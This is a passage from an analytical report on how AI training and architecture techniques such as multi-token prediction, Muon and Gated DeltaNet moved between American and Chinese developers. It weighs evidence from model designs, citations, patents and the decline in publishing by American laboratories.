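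The benefit of extra prediction heads depended on the model's size and the subject. Among models trained on code, the smallest did worse with several heads, but one with 13 billion parameters solved 12 per cent more HumanEval problems than its counterpart with one head. On multiple-choice tests in ordinary language, two heads made no difference and four slightly lowered scores. Two heads improved results on school mathematics after 200 billion tokens of training but worsened them after 500 billion. The extra heads can also speed up generation, because the model can check several guessed tokens in one pass. With four heads, it accepted an average of 2.5 out of 3 guesses on code and ran three times as fast.

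DeepSeek says that this paper inspired the version it put into V3, which appeared eight months later. Meta's heads guess independently, so the head that predicts the second token does not know what the first one will be. DeepSeek replaced them with a small extra module that does know. For token *i*, the module takes the main model's final vector h*ᵢ* and the embedding of the next token (its initial vector), joins them, and multiplies the result by a matrix M:

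h′*ᵢ* = M [h*ᵢ* ; Emb(t*ᵢ₊₁*)]

Another transformer layer then processes h′*ᵢ*, and the model's usual output layer uses the result to predict token *i* + 2. DeepSeek added the error of this prediction to the training loss with a weight of 0.3, later reduced to 0.1. It tested the module on two mixture-of-experts models.

| Test | 16 billion parameters, without | With | 229 billion parameters, without | With |
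|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 20.7 | 26.8 | 44.5 | 53.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 25.4 | 31.4 | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 10.7 | 12.6 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50.0 | 53.3 | 67.5 | 66.6 |

Programming scores improved most, as they had at Meta, but HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the larger model's nine-point gain represents just 15 more problems solved. On MBPP, another programming test, the same model gained 0.6 points. Meta had kept its comparisons equal by removing a layer from the main model for each head it added. DeepSeek added its module without removing layers, so the models that had it also received more computation in training. After training, an operator can discard the module or use it to guess upcoming tokens.

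American developers also use the technique. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), a comparison of optimisers that draws on Nvidia's Nemotron designs, includes a 72-billion-parameter model with multi-token prediction layers. An American engineer could have started from Meta's paper, DeepSeek's or both, so this does not establish that the technique returned from China. However, DeepSeek's tests covered a model more than 17 times as large as Meta's largest, which would have made them more relevant to anyone planning a large mixture-of-experts model.

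### Muon

The American researcher Keller Jordan developed the Muon optimiser in 2024 for a public contest to train a small copy of GPT-2 as fast as possible. Muon evens out the update across the directions of a whole matrix of parameters, whereas AdamW adjusts each parameter separately.

Let G*ₜ* be the gradient at step *t*, the matrix that shows how to change each parameter to reduce the error. Muon keeps a running total and "orthogonalises" it:

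M*ₜ* = μ M*ₜ₋₁* + G*ₜ*

O*ₜ* ≈ U Vᵀ, where M*ₜ* = U Σ Vᵀ

W*ₜ* = W*ₜ₋₁* − η O*ₜ*

The middle line splits M*ₜ* into a set of perpendicular directions (U and V) and its strength in each (Σ), then sets all the strengths to about one. Without this step, a few strong directions dominate and the model learns little along the rest. W is the matrix of parameters, and μ and η are settings.

Calculating the split exactly would be slow. Muon instead scales the matrix down and applies a polynomial to it five times, each time changing every strength *x* to 3.4445*x* − 4.7750*x*³ + 2.0315*x*⁵. If one direction starts ten times as strong as another, at 0.995 and 0.0995, they end at 0.70 and 0.71. Both fall short of one, but they are almost equal.

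*Muon optimizer* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports that Muon improves sample efficiency by over 30 per cent and adds less than 3 per cent to running time. Muon improved the record for reaching GPT-2's performance by a factor of 1.35, and cut the record on a standard image test from 3.3 seconds to 2.6 on one Nvidia A100 chip. These were very small models, and many optimisers that look good on small models disappoint on large ones.

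In February 2025, Liu, Su and colleagues at Moonshot reported in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* that Muon's advantage shrank as models and training runs grew. Jianlin Su, who invented RoPE, had moved to Moonshot and had already written a blog post about Muon in 2024. One of the two causes the team found was that parameters kept growing until the 16-bit number format could no longer store them precisely. The team therefore added weight decay, which shrinks the parameters during training and is also used in AdamW. In a trial on an 800-million-parameter model, Muon learned faster at first without weight decay, but with weight decay it reached a lower loss and also beat AdamW.

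The other cause was the shape of the matrices. For a matrix with A rows and B columns, the typical size of an entry in Muon's update is 1/√max(A, B). That comes to 0.012 for a matrix of 7,168 by 2,048, but 0.044 for one of 128 by 512, so small matrices change nearly four times as fast. Moonshot cancelled the difference:

W*ₜ* = W*ₜ₋₁* − η (0.2 √max(A, B) O*ₜ* + λ W*ₜ₋₁*)

The typical entry is now 0.2 regardless of shape, which is close to what AdamW produces, so a developer can keep the learning rate already tuned for AdamW. The last term is the shrinkage, with strength λ.

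In Moonshot's own comparison, Muon with both changes needed about 52 per cent of the computation that AdamW needed to reach the same loss. Moonshot then trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens, and published the model, several intermediate versions and the software for running Muon on many chips. But *MuonAll* (2025) points out that when Moonshot fine-tuned a public model with Muon, the results only matched those of AdamW.

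Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model released in July 2025, required another fix to Muon. Attention scores in some heads grew large enough to risk destabilising training. Moonshot's variant, MuonClip, checks the largest score in each head and shrinks the query and key matrices when it exceeds a limit. If the limit is 100 and a score reaches 400, halving both matrices brings it back to 100. Su also wrote a public explanation of why Moonshot had chosen Muon (*muon muonclip*, 2026).

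American researchers responded to Moonshot's work within two months. In April 2025, *Dion* (2025), by a team at Microsoft, cited the 16-billion-parameter run and considered whether Muon would suit a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. At that size, Muon should in theory add only 0.5 per cent to the computation. But Muon needs a whole matrix at once, and large training runs store each matrix in pieces, so chips running Moonshot's software repeat some of each other's work. Dion, the paper's alternative to Muon, is designed to divide the work better. *Gram Newton-Schulz*, from the website of the Princeton computer scientist Tri Dao, presents a faster way to even out the directions. It lists Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-5 among the leading models whose use of Muon made it worth speeding up.

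Muon has also performed well in tests on American designs. Essential AI, co-founded by Ashish Vaswani, first author of the transformer paper, found in 2025 that Muon beat AdamW in models of up to 4 billion parameters. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* tested it on a larger model, a Nemotron with 30 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. Muon matched or beat AdamW at the usual batch size and, unlike AdamW, kept improving as the batches grew. Larger batches let a developer spread training over more chips, so this advantage may matter more than the saving in computation.

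### Linear attention

Muon is a training method, while linear attention changes how a model stores the text it has read. If a layer omits the softmax, its output for a query q is Σ*ⱼ* v*ⱼ* (k*ⱼ* · q), which equals (Σ*ⱼ* v*ⱼ* k*ⱼ*ᵀ) q. The sum in brackets is a matrix S of fixed size, so the model can add each new token to S and discard the token's key and value. With keys and values of 128 entries, S holds 16,384 numbers per head, as many as an ordinary cache uses for 64 tokens. The drawback, according to Tan and colleagues, is that the model can no longer look up individual past tokens.

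Simple addition also clutters the memory. Suppose the model has stored the value 5 under some key and then meets the value 9 under the same key. A later query for that key returns 14. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024), by Songlin Yang of MIT and two Nvidia researchers, combined two earlier remedies in a design called Gated DeltaNet:

S*ₜ* = α*ₜ* S*ₜ₋₁* (I − β*ₜ* k*ₜ* k*ₜ*ᵀ) + β*ₜ* v*ₜ* k*ₜ*ᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix and the keys have length one. The part with β*ₜ* comes from the earlier design DeltaNet and erases what the memory held under the current key before writing the new value. If β*ₜ* is 1, the query in the example returns 9, and if it is 0.5 (with α*ₜ* at 1) it returns 7. The gate α*ₜ*, like the one in the American design Mamba2, fades the whole memory. If α*ₜ* stays at 0.9, anything stored under an unrelated key loses a tenth of its strength with every token. The model calculates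 both numbers from the current token, so it can learn when to overwrite and when to forget.

Gated DeltaNet consistently outperformed Mamba2 and DeltaNet in the paper's tests. A hybrid that combined it with attention performed better still and trained faster.

Chinese developers then used the hybrid form in much larger models. In September 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3-Next, which uses Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers and softmax attention in the fourth. A month later Moonshot presented Kimi Linear, whose memory layers extend Gated DeltaNet with a separate decay rate for each component of the key. When three of every four layers hold a fixed-size memory, the part of the cache that grows with the text is a quarter of the size it would be with softmax attention in every layer.

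The evidence does not support a third step, in which Gated DeltaNet returned to the United States. American developers can take the technique directly from the MIT and Nvidia paper, so its use in an American model would not show that Alibaba or Moonshot had influenced the choice. Nvidia used Mamba layers instead of Gated DeltaNet in Nemotron 3, although two of its researchers co-wrote the Gated DeltaNet paper.

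### How soon others would have got there

Moonshot's report on Muon notes that others had worked on similar repairs. Another contributor to the Muon project had added shrinkage at about the same time and seen an improvement, and at least two other groups or individuals had discussed how to correct for a matrix's shape. If Moonshot had kept both repairs secret, American developers would probably have had them within a few months, but they would have waited longer for evidence that the repairs were enough for a training run of 5.7 trillion tokens.

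Multi-token prediction was public for years, but few developers used it. Gloeckle and colleagues credit the idea to a 2020 paper by Weizhen Qi and colleagues, a team from Microsoft and Chinese universities, and trace the use of extra heads for faster generation to a 2018 paper from Google. They think developers overlooked the idea because it helps only in large models. Their experiments took about 500,000 chip-hours, nearly a fifth of what DeepSeek used for V3, so a university group could have had the same idea without being able to find out that it worked.

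DeepSeek therefore probably depended on Meta's publication to some degree, as it acknowledges. But it could also work from EAGLE, a method for speeding up generation that other researchers had published in January 2024. DeepSeek notes that its way of passing each token to the next prediction resembles EAGLE's. A developer who knew EAGLE and could afford trials at 229 billion parameters might have tried the same thing in training before long.

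Inventing a technique often takes little computation. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 techniques used in pre-training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A quarter required almost no computation to develop, and about half could have been developed with no more than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with only eight Nvidia H100 chips. Hundreds of groups have that much computing power, which makes independent rediscovery likely. However, Barnett counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each technique, leaving out failed attempts and later trials at scale. Those later trials were much of the important work on Muon and multi-token prediction.

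Readers need such trials because technical reports contain many untested ideas. In a sample of 40 reports, Türkoğlu found 73 claims of a new design or training method. Only 19 came with a controlled comparison, and 34 came with no comparison. When a capable laboratory picks one of these ideas, tests it on a large model and publishes the outcome, its competitors no longer have to test the others. R1 had a similar effect on reinforcement learning. A researcher estimating the uplift from a paper should therefore consider how hard it would be for a competitor to check the result, as well as how hard it would be to think of the idea.

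Some techniques clearly depended on earlier ones. YaRN adjusts RoPE's rotation speeds and MuonClip repairs a fault that appeared under Muon, so neither would exist in its present form if the earlier method had stayed private. Developers might still have had the capability by other means. Without RoPE, they could have used an older way of encoding distance, or ALiBi, which Ofir Press and colleagues in the United States published four months after RoPE. ALiBi lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the tokens, and some American developers used it in large models. Without RoPE, models might have been somewhat worse, but developers probably wouldn't have been delayed by many months.

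These techniques are hard to credit to one country. Su invented RoPE in Shenzhen and later helped adapt Muon, an American optimiser, in Beijing. Muon would count as American by first publication, but Moonshot did much of the work that made it usable in a model with a trillion parameters. Jordan had released Muon as code and a write-up online, so restricting only formal papers would not have kept it from Moonshot.

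## What citations, patents and model designs say about the balance

Either country can look like the borrower, depending on which techniques one picks as examples. Several researchers have instead counted large numbers of finished models, conference papers, patents and citations. Their results seem contradictory at first. Some find that Chinese inventors still rely heavily on American work, some that they need it less every year, and some that the two countries are diverging.

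### Thirty-six techniques in two models

Barnett's catalogue of 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 lists a country of origin for each one, which makes it the most direct count of borrowing in finished models. It includes innovations that Meta or DeepSeek named only as inspiration.

| Country of origin | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 6 |
| United States with Britain or France | 1 | 1 |
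| Britain | 2 | 2 |
| Germany | 1 | 1 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 |
| Singapore | 0 | 1 |
| China | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 24 | 17 |

Five innovations, including the transformer, appear in both columns. Eleven of DeepSeek-V3's 17 innovations (65 per cent) came from outside China. Llama 3 used one Chinese innovation, RoPE.

Barnett warns that developers are more likely to cite their own organisation's work, so the catalogue probably overstates China's contribution. DeepSeek developed five of the six Chinese innovations in V3. These include its version of Meta's multi-token prediction and its test of OpenAI's fill-in-the-middle training, and the catalogue also lists both originals. Of the 12 innovations DeepSeek took from other organisations, only RoPE was Chinese.

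The catalogue also omits Google's GShard, although it includes DeepSeek's later mixture-of-experts design. It leaves out YaRN too, which DeepSeek used to extend V3's context window. Both omissions make DeepSeek look more self-sufficient than it was. Barnett acknowledges that the method ignores the earlier work behind each innovation.

The Llama 3 column is weaker evidence about American borrowing than it seems. Two of the six Chinese innovations appeared after Meta published its Llama 3 report in July 2024, and three others appeared in the seven months before, so Meta had little or no time to adopt these five. The catalogue also covers only pretraining, so it leaves out GRPO, the Chinese method that Western developers have adopted most widely.

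Counting entries gives the transformer the same weight as a minor saving in memory. An alternative is to weight each innovation by the computation its developers used for experiments. By Barnett's estimates, the experiments behind the six Chinese innovations in V3 took about 5.4 × 10²³ operations and those behind the eleven foreign ones about 5.7 × 10²³, which raises China's share from 35 per cent to 49 per cent. But computation is evidently a poor guide to an innovation's value, since Meta's paper on multi-token prediction accounts for two-thirds of the foreign total and the transformer for less than a ten-thousandth.

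### Joint papers and borrowed models

Of the 5,290 papers accepted for the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, 141 (2.7 per cent) had authors at both American and Chinese institutions, according to an analysis WIRED published in January 2026. Meta's Llama models were a key part of 106 papers from Chinese institutions, and Alibaba's Qwen models were part of 63 papers by American authors. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) connects the analysis to a wider rise in the use of Chinese models. By January 2026, people had downloaded Qwen models from Hugging Face more than 700 million times, more often than Llama.

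These papers are recent and the analysis covers both directions, but it measures the use of models more than the adoption of methods. A researcher who invents a way to compress models needs a model to test it on, and may choose Qwen because it is free and comes in convenient sizes. That researcher benefits from Alibaba's release of the weights, but may not need anything in the company's technical reports.

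It is also hard to compare 106 with 63 without knowing how many papers each country contributed. KrASIA, an Asian business news site, reports that Chinese institutions were among the biggest sources of papers at the conference and that Tsinghua University was the most common affiliation. If Chinese institutions wrote more papers than American ones, they would have used Llama in more of them even if both groups were equally likely to use foreign models.

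Researchers in the United States and China wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, cited in The National's *Chart of the week* (2025). Yet AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, describe such papers as relatively rare. They examined 5.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2021 and found fewer than 1,000 joint papers a year before 2010. The number then rose, but remained a small fraction of either country's output. The findings are compatible because the two largest producers can be each other's most frequent partners and still write most of their papers separately.

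AlShebli and colleagues also found that much of this collaboration involves scientists who have moved between the two countries. Among AI scientists in China who had moved there from the United States, 54 per cent of papers had an American-based co-author, compared with 3 per cent for similar scientists who had not. For scientists who had moved the other way, the figures were 42 and 1.5 per cent. A joint paper therefore often reflects an existing working relationship, in which researchers can share much that they never publish. Joint papers also do not show which way knowledge flowed, because an author list does not record who taught whom.

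Joint papers led from China attracted more citations throughout the period than other papers from the same year with teams of the same size and last authors at the same institutions. Joint papers led from the United States did so in the last five years. More citations need not mean better work, because a team in two countries has colleagues in both who may cite it. But the advantage persisted when the researchers excluded citations from the lead author's own country.

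### AI patents and the work they cite

Patents are a more formal record of who built on whom, because they list earlier inventions. In *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026), Fang, Gu and colleagues trained a language model to recognise AI patents from their text. On a labelled test set, 97 per cent of the patents it flagged were about AI, and it found 91 per cent of the AI patents in the set. For the US patent office's own classifier, the figures were 41 and 38 per cent. Fang and colleagues applied their model to American patents granted from 1976 to 2023 and Chinese patents granted from 2010 to 2023.

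A raw count of citations would mislead, because China grants far more AI patents than it used to. It granted 183,302 in 2023, against 48,197 in the United States. The researchers therefore adjusted for the number of patents available to cite. For Chinese AI patents in a given year, their measure is

p = (citations to American patents / number of earlier American patents) ÷ (citations to Chinese patents / number of earlier Chinese patents)

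If p is 1, a Chinese inventor is as likely to cite any given American patent as any given Chinese one, and if p is 0.5, half as likely. The same formula with the countries swapped measures American reliance on China.

Both measures have risen since about 2005, which is evidence against a technological separation. But the dependence is lopsided. Chinese AI patents cite American patents more heavily than other Chinese patents do, while American AI patents cite Chinese ones less heavily than other American patents do. The imbalance is greatest in algorithms and data-intensive fields and smaller in hardware. Stanford SCCEI's summary of the research, *China Leads the World in AI Patents, but Still Learns More from America*, describes the dependence as deepening.

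The measure may understate the imbalance because the American total includes patents from as far back as 1976, many of which nobody would cite today. Including them makes Chinese inventors look less interested in American work than they are, and American inventors more interested in Chinese work.

The data have other, more serious problems. The American group appears to consist of all patents granted in the United States, regardless of who owns them, since its leading holders include Samsung, Canon and Sony. A Chinese patent that cites a Samsung patent may therefore count as relying on America. The definition of AI is also broad. Planning is the largest of the seven fields in both countries, and natural language processing, the field closest to large language models, is the smallest. Finally, a developer can use a published method in a model without filing a patent, as DeepSeek did with much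 of what it took from Google and Meta.

### Fewer links than chance would predict

The trend looks different for papers. In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) studied about 2 million AI papers published from 1990 to 2021. For each year, they built 500 random networks in which each country kept roughly the same number of partners and the same total of foreign citations or joint papers, but those links were distributed at random. They then measured how many standard deviations the real number of links between two countries was above or below the random average.

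Since 2008, researchers in the United States and China have exchanged more citations and written more joint AI papers than those in any other pair of countries, and both numbers have grown. Still, both were lower than expected by chance, and the shortfall widened between 2000 and 2021. Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China, while France, Canada and Japan moved closer to both.

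The American and Chinese shortfall may partly reflect a general tendency for big research systems to become centres of their own networks, though politics may also explain some of it. Gallo and colleagues found that most of the largest producers of AI research were moving apart from one another. Within Europe, too, the most productive countries drew closer to smaller neighbours and further from each other. The American and Chinese shortfall also began to grow long before the recent restrictions on technology.

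Gallo and colleagues add citations in the two directions together, so their results can't show who depends on whom. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured each direction separately in *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations*, a study of 39 million papers from 2000 to 2022. After adjusting for the distance between cities and how much each city published, they found that China's tendency to cite American research far exceeded the reverse. American researchers showed almost no tendency to cite Chinese work more than the model predicted. The preference for working together had fallen since 2015. These results cover all sciences rather than AI alone, though the pattern was similar across the broad fields they examined.

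A country that publishes many papers can also have a high rate of domestic citation without preferring domestic work. Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, mention a Japanese finding that 62 per cent of citations to China's most-cited papers come from within China, compared with 24 per cent for the United States. They randomly reshuffled the citations among more than 44 million papers, preserving publication years and the number of citations each paper gave and received. Because China publishes so much, many Chinese papers still cited Chinese papers after the reshuffling. In the real network, Chinese authors cited domestic work more often than chance would predict, but the excess had shrunk steadily for about fifteen years. This study, too, covers all sciences, not just AI.

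### Chinese patents and American science

*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (Chen and Esposito, 2026) reports the results that point most strongly to Chinese independence. It examines which countries produce the science behind Chinese inventions. Citations in Chinese patents are a poor guide to this because they favour papers in Chinese and are patchy before 2010. Chen and Esposito instead translated the titles and abstracts of 6.7 million Chinese patents and looked for scientific phrases that also appeared in earlier papers. They divided the credit for each phrase equally among the papers that contained it.

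In 2000, papers from the United States received 32 per cent of the credit and papers from China 1 per cent. China's share overtook the American share in 2021, and by 2025 China had 26 per cent and the United States 17 per cent. China was also ahead in AI by 2025, and the United States kept a small lead only in biotechnology, quantum technology and high-performance computing.

This method credits the countries that write about an idea, even if the idea came from elsewhere. If a Chinese patent contains a phrase that Google researchers coined, and Chinese authors wrote 40 of the 100 papers that use it, China receives 40 per cent of the credit for that phrase. China's share of the credit can also rise because it publishes more, even if inventors don't change what they read. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, found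 that China's share of the world's AI papers grew from under 5 per cent to nearly 36 per cent over the same period.

Chen and Esposito dealt with part of this problem by crediting each phrase to the country where it first appeared. In 2025, 41 per cent of phrases more than ten years old when the patent was filed came from the United States and 3 per cent from China. Of the newer phrases, 46 per cent came from China and 12 per cent from the United States. Most phrases in Chinese patents are old, so Chinese inventors still build largely on ideas from abroad, but those ideas have been public too long for anyone to withhold them now.

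The newer phrases matter more to someone deciding whether to publish, but the evidence on them is weak for AI. The main analysis covers papers in journals with an impact factor of at least 1, which probably excludes most of the conference papers and preprints in which AI researchers describe their methods. The collection of papers dates from January 2024 and the phrase dictionary ends in 2023, so a patent filed in 2025 can't match a phrase that first appeared in 2024, such as the names of MLA and GRPO. The breakdown into old and new phrases also combines all technologies, so a strong Chinese record in new battery materials would raise the total regardless of the record in language models.

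### How all of these results can be true

Most of the disagreement comes from what each researcher compares the flow with. Suppose that in one year Chinese authors cite 400 American works, 200 Chinese ones and 400 from elsewhere, and that the available literature consists of 4,000 American, 1,000 Chinese and 5,000 other works. Some years later they cite 900, 1,500 and 1,600, and the literature has grown to 6,000, 7,000 and 8,000. Four reasonable measures of their reliance on America then give different answers:

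| Measure | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to American work | 400 | 900 |
| American share of all citations | 40% | 22.5% |
| Chance of citing a given American work, relative to a given Chinese one | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| American share of foreign citations, relative to the American share of foreign literature | 1.13 | 0.84 |

The first measure rises because everyone is publishing and citing more. The second, which resembles the share that Chen and Esposito report, falls because there is much more Chinese work to cite. The third, which Fang and colleagues used for patents, rises because citations per American work grew by half, while citations per Chinese work grew by only 7 per cent. The fourth, a simplified version of the comparison by Gallo and colleagues, falls because the authors have turned towards other foreign countries faster than towards the United States.

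The best measure depends on the question. The American share of the work cited in China gives some idea of how much Chinese groups would lose if American groups stopped publishing. The relative chance that Chinese inventors cite an American work is better evidence of how useful they find a typical one. A researcher with one paper to publish might care more about the second measure, since a single paper hardly changes the total supply.

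The studies also examine different kinds of work. Patents overrepresent companies and inventions that someone expects to sell, while papers overrepresent universities. If a DeepSeek engineer reads a Google paper and changes a model's router, there may be no trace in patents or papers apart from a reference in a technical report. Of these sources, only Barnett's catalogue captures such borrowing.

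The data used by Gallo and colleagues and by AlShebli and colleagues end in 2021, before Meta released LLaMA and before DeepSeek existed. According to figures from the think tank Carnegie China, reported in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, the share of top AI researchers working in China rose from 27.1 per cent in 2022 to 40.6 per cent in 2025, while the American share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 per cent. The two studies therefore describe a field in which American institutions had a much larger part.

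The network study by Gallo and colleagues and Hung's publication shares both depend on OpenAlex, a public database of research. Hung notes that only about 51 per cent of the database's AI papers list the authors' institutions. If this information is missing more often for one country's papers than for another's, both studies' estimates of that country's share will be wrong.

### What a borrowed idea was worth

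None of these studies measures how much a borrowed idea improved a model. A citation may refer to an essential method, a minor convenience or a rival approach that the authors rejected. Barnett's catalogue is limited to innovations that developers used, but each entry still counts once, however much it helped.

Barnett suggests that future work could estimate each innovation's compute-equivalent gain, meaning how many times as much computation a developer would need to get the same result without it. In Moonshot's tests, for example, Muon needed about 52 per cent of AdamW's computation, a gain of about 1.9 (1 / 0.52). Estimates for all 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3 would allow a comparison of the foreign and Chinese contributions by value.

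A scale based on training computation would still give MLA little credit, because MLA mainly makes a model cheaper to run. Gains also overlap, so two techniques that each double efficiency may do much less than quadruple it together. Most of the later entries would have no purpose without the transformer, and it is unclear how to divide credit between a foundation and what others have built on it.

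Even a complete record of the gains from published techniques would not show how much publication helped a developer, because the developer might soon have found even a very valuable technique independently. The histories of particular techniques provide some evidence on this, but no large dataset does.

### Direction, size and trend

For the period up to about 2023, there is fairly strong evidence that Chinese groups took more from American work than the reverse. Model designs, AI patents and citations across the sciences all support this, and because these sources have different weaknesses, a single error is unlikely to explain their agreement. Some ideas also flowed to the United States throughout, and American patents were citing Chinese ones more intensively well before DeepSeek's success.

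The size of the imbalance is much less certain. The share of foreign innovations in DeepSeek-V3 (65 per cent) is about sixteen times the share of Chinese ones in Llama 3 (4 per cent), but that ratio comes from only two models and depends on a single Chinese entry in Llama 3. If Meta had used one more Chinese technique, the ratio would have fallen by half. It also compares everything DeepSeek took from abroad with what Meta took from China alone.

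The trend depends on the measure, but the total volume of exchange has clearly grown, and Chinese inventors can draw on far more domestic research than in 2010. They would probably lose less now if a typical American paper stayed private, because they are more likely to have a Chinese substitute. Their loss may have shrunk less in AI algorithms, where Chinese patents still lean towards American work.

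Statistics on the flow back to the United States since 2024 are limited. The patent data end in 2023, Barnett's catalogue covers Llama 3, which Meta finished too early to reflect this period, and the NeurIPS figures mostly measure the use of downloaded models. The best evidence is the adoption of particular techniques, such as the use of GRPO by Ai2, Microsoft and Nvidia. A similar catalogue of Olmo 3 or Nemotron 3 that also covered reinforcement learning would probably contain several more Chinese entries than the one for Llama 3.

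## What the published record leaves out

Counts of borrowed techniques, such as Barnett's, cover only what developers have published. The leading American laboratories have described their methods in much less detail since 2023, so some of their best ideas are probably missing from these counts. Knowledge also moves between the two countries through downloaded models, commercial models' answers, and researchers who change jobs. Export law limits some of this movement, and both governments have been revising their rules.

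### What American laboratories stopped publishing

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its number of layers and the make-up of its training text. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, the company withheld all of these details, citing competition and the safety implications of such large models. Google's researchers described the 540-billion-parameter PaLM model at length in 2022, but in 2023 they withheld the size and architecture of its successor, PaLM 2. Anthropic has never published the architecture of a Claude model.

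Google DeepMind has made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former scientists told the *Financial Times* about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). They reportedly aimed to protect Google's competitive position. One researcher told the newspaper that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer paper today.

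Anthropic has applied the same caution to a safety assessment. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up research inside the company. METR could state its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it had removed confidential details that might help other developers move faster. This is an example of the spillover problem, and Anthropic's explanation does not distinguish between American and Chinese developers.

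Laboratories have begun to release more measurements, though not the methods behind them. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed reporting how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a curve showing how well successive OpenAI models predict text. Anthropic's chief science officer responded with the equivalent curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and said that laboratories rarely share such data.

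### How o1 guided competitors without a paper

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024. It said that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason at length before answering. It also published two graphs showing that accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose with the computation used for reinforcement learning and with the computation used to reason about each question. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or its method of scoring answers. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, showing them only a summary, partly for competitive reasons, since other developers could have trained on the full text.

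DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later, on 20 November, and Alibaba followed within days. Google had one by December, so American competitors reacted to the announcement about as quickly as Chinese ones did. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later acknowledged that OpenAI had been first with reasoning models, and said that Anthropic had since made its own innovations.

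After the announcement, these companies had a reason to spend computing power on long runs of reinforcement learning, but they had to find a method themselves. Many outsiders guessed that o1 searched through a tree of partial solutions, or that OpenAI had trained a second model to score each step of its reasoning. DeepSeek tried both ideas and reported in the R1 paper that it could not make either work well at scale. It succeeded with simple rewards for correct answers. If OpenAI had published its method, DeepSeek might have skipped those failed experiments.

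It is hard to say how much o1 sped up DeepSeek's work on reasoning models. DeepSeek had published GRPO seven months before o1 was announced and was already using reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning, so it would probably have tried longer runs eventually. The o1 announcement may have changed how soon it did so and how much it was willing to spend. R1 appeared on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1, and anyone could then read about a method that worked, though OpenAI could still keep its particular settings and data secret.

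Withholding a paper seems less effective at keeping a method from competitors if the result will be public. A safety researcher who keeps a training method private but reports that it doubled a model's efficiency has given competitors a reason to look for it.

### What American executives said about DeepSeek

Mark Zuckerberg spoke most directly about learning from DeepSeek. On Meta's earnings call of 29 January 2025, nine days after R1's release, he said that DeepSeek had done several novel things that Meta was still digesting, and that Meta hoped to implement some of the advances in its own systems. He described this as normal in the industry, whether or not the competitor is Chinese. Meta has not published a list of what it went on to adopt. Llama 4, released that April, was the first Llama model to use a mixture of experts, but Meta could have taken that idea from Google or Mistral as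 easily as from DeepSeek.

The day before Meta's call, Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, congratulated DeepSeek on R1 and wrote that it had independently found some of the core ideas that OpenAI had used in o1. If he was right, a historian who relied on publications would credit those ideas to the wrong laboratory. Chen had an interest in establishing that OpenAI came first, and outsiders can't check his claim because OpenAI has not published the work. Every comparison based on papers omits unpublished work. Chinese laboratories publish more of their best methods than the leading American ones do, so the record probably overstates how many ideas began in China.

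Amodei also credited DeepSeek with real innovation in a January 2025 essay, singling out V3's handling of the key-value cache and its use of mixture of experts. A few months after R1's release, he spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He called DeepSeek the first Chinese company to produce the same kind of engineering innovations as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and said this worried him. He did not say that Anthropic had adopted any of DeepSeek's innovations.

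These statements suited the speakers' other positions, since Zuckerberg was defending open weights and Amodei was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports. The statements are still useful evidence that senior people at American laboratories read DeepSeek's papers closely. The laboratories' own publications would hardly show this, because companies that don't describe their models have no occasion to cite anyone.

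### The value of an unpublished algorithm

Kaplan wrote on 4 December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, about thirty times what DeepSeek used for V3. Outside estimates of Claude's training computation had typically been too high. Anyone who relied on them probably attributed to chips some of the progress that came from unpublished methods.

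At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei described some of these methods as "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was asking for government help against industrial espionage, so he had a reason to choose a large number. But a short piece of code could plausibly be that expensive, because finding the right one may take hundreds of failed experiments that a competitor who obtains it can skip.

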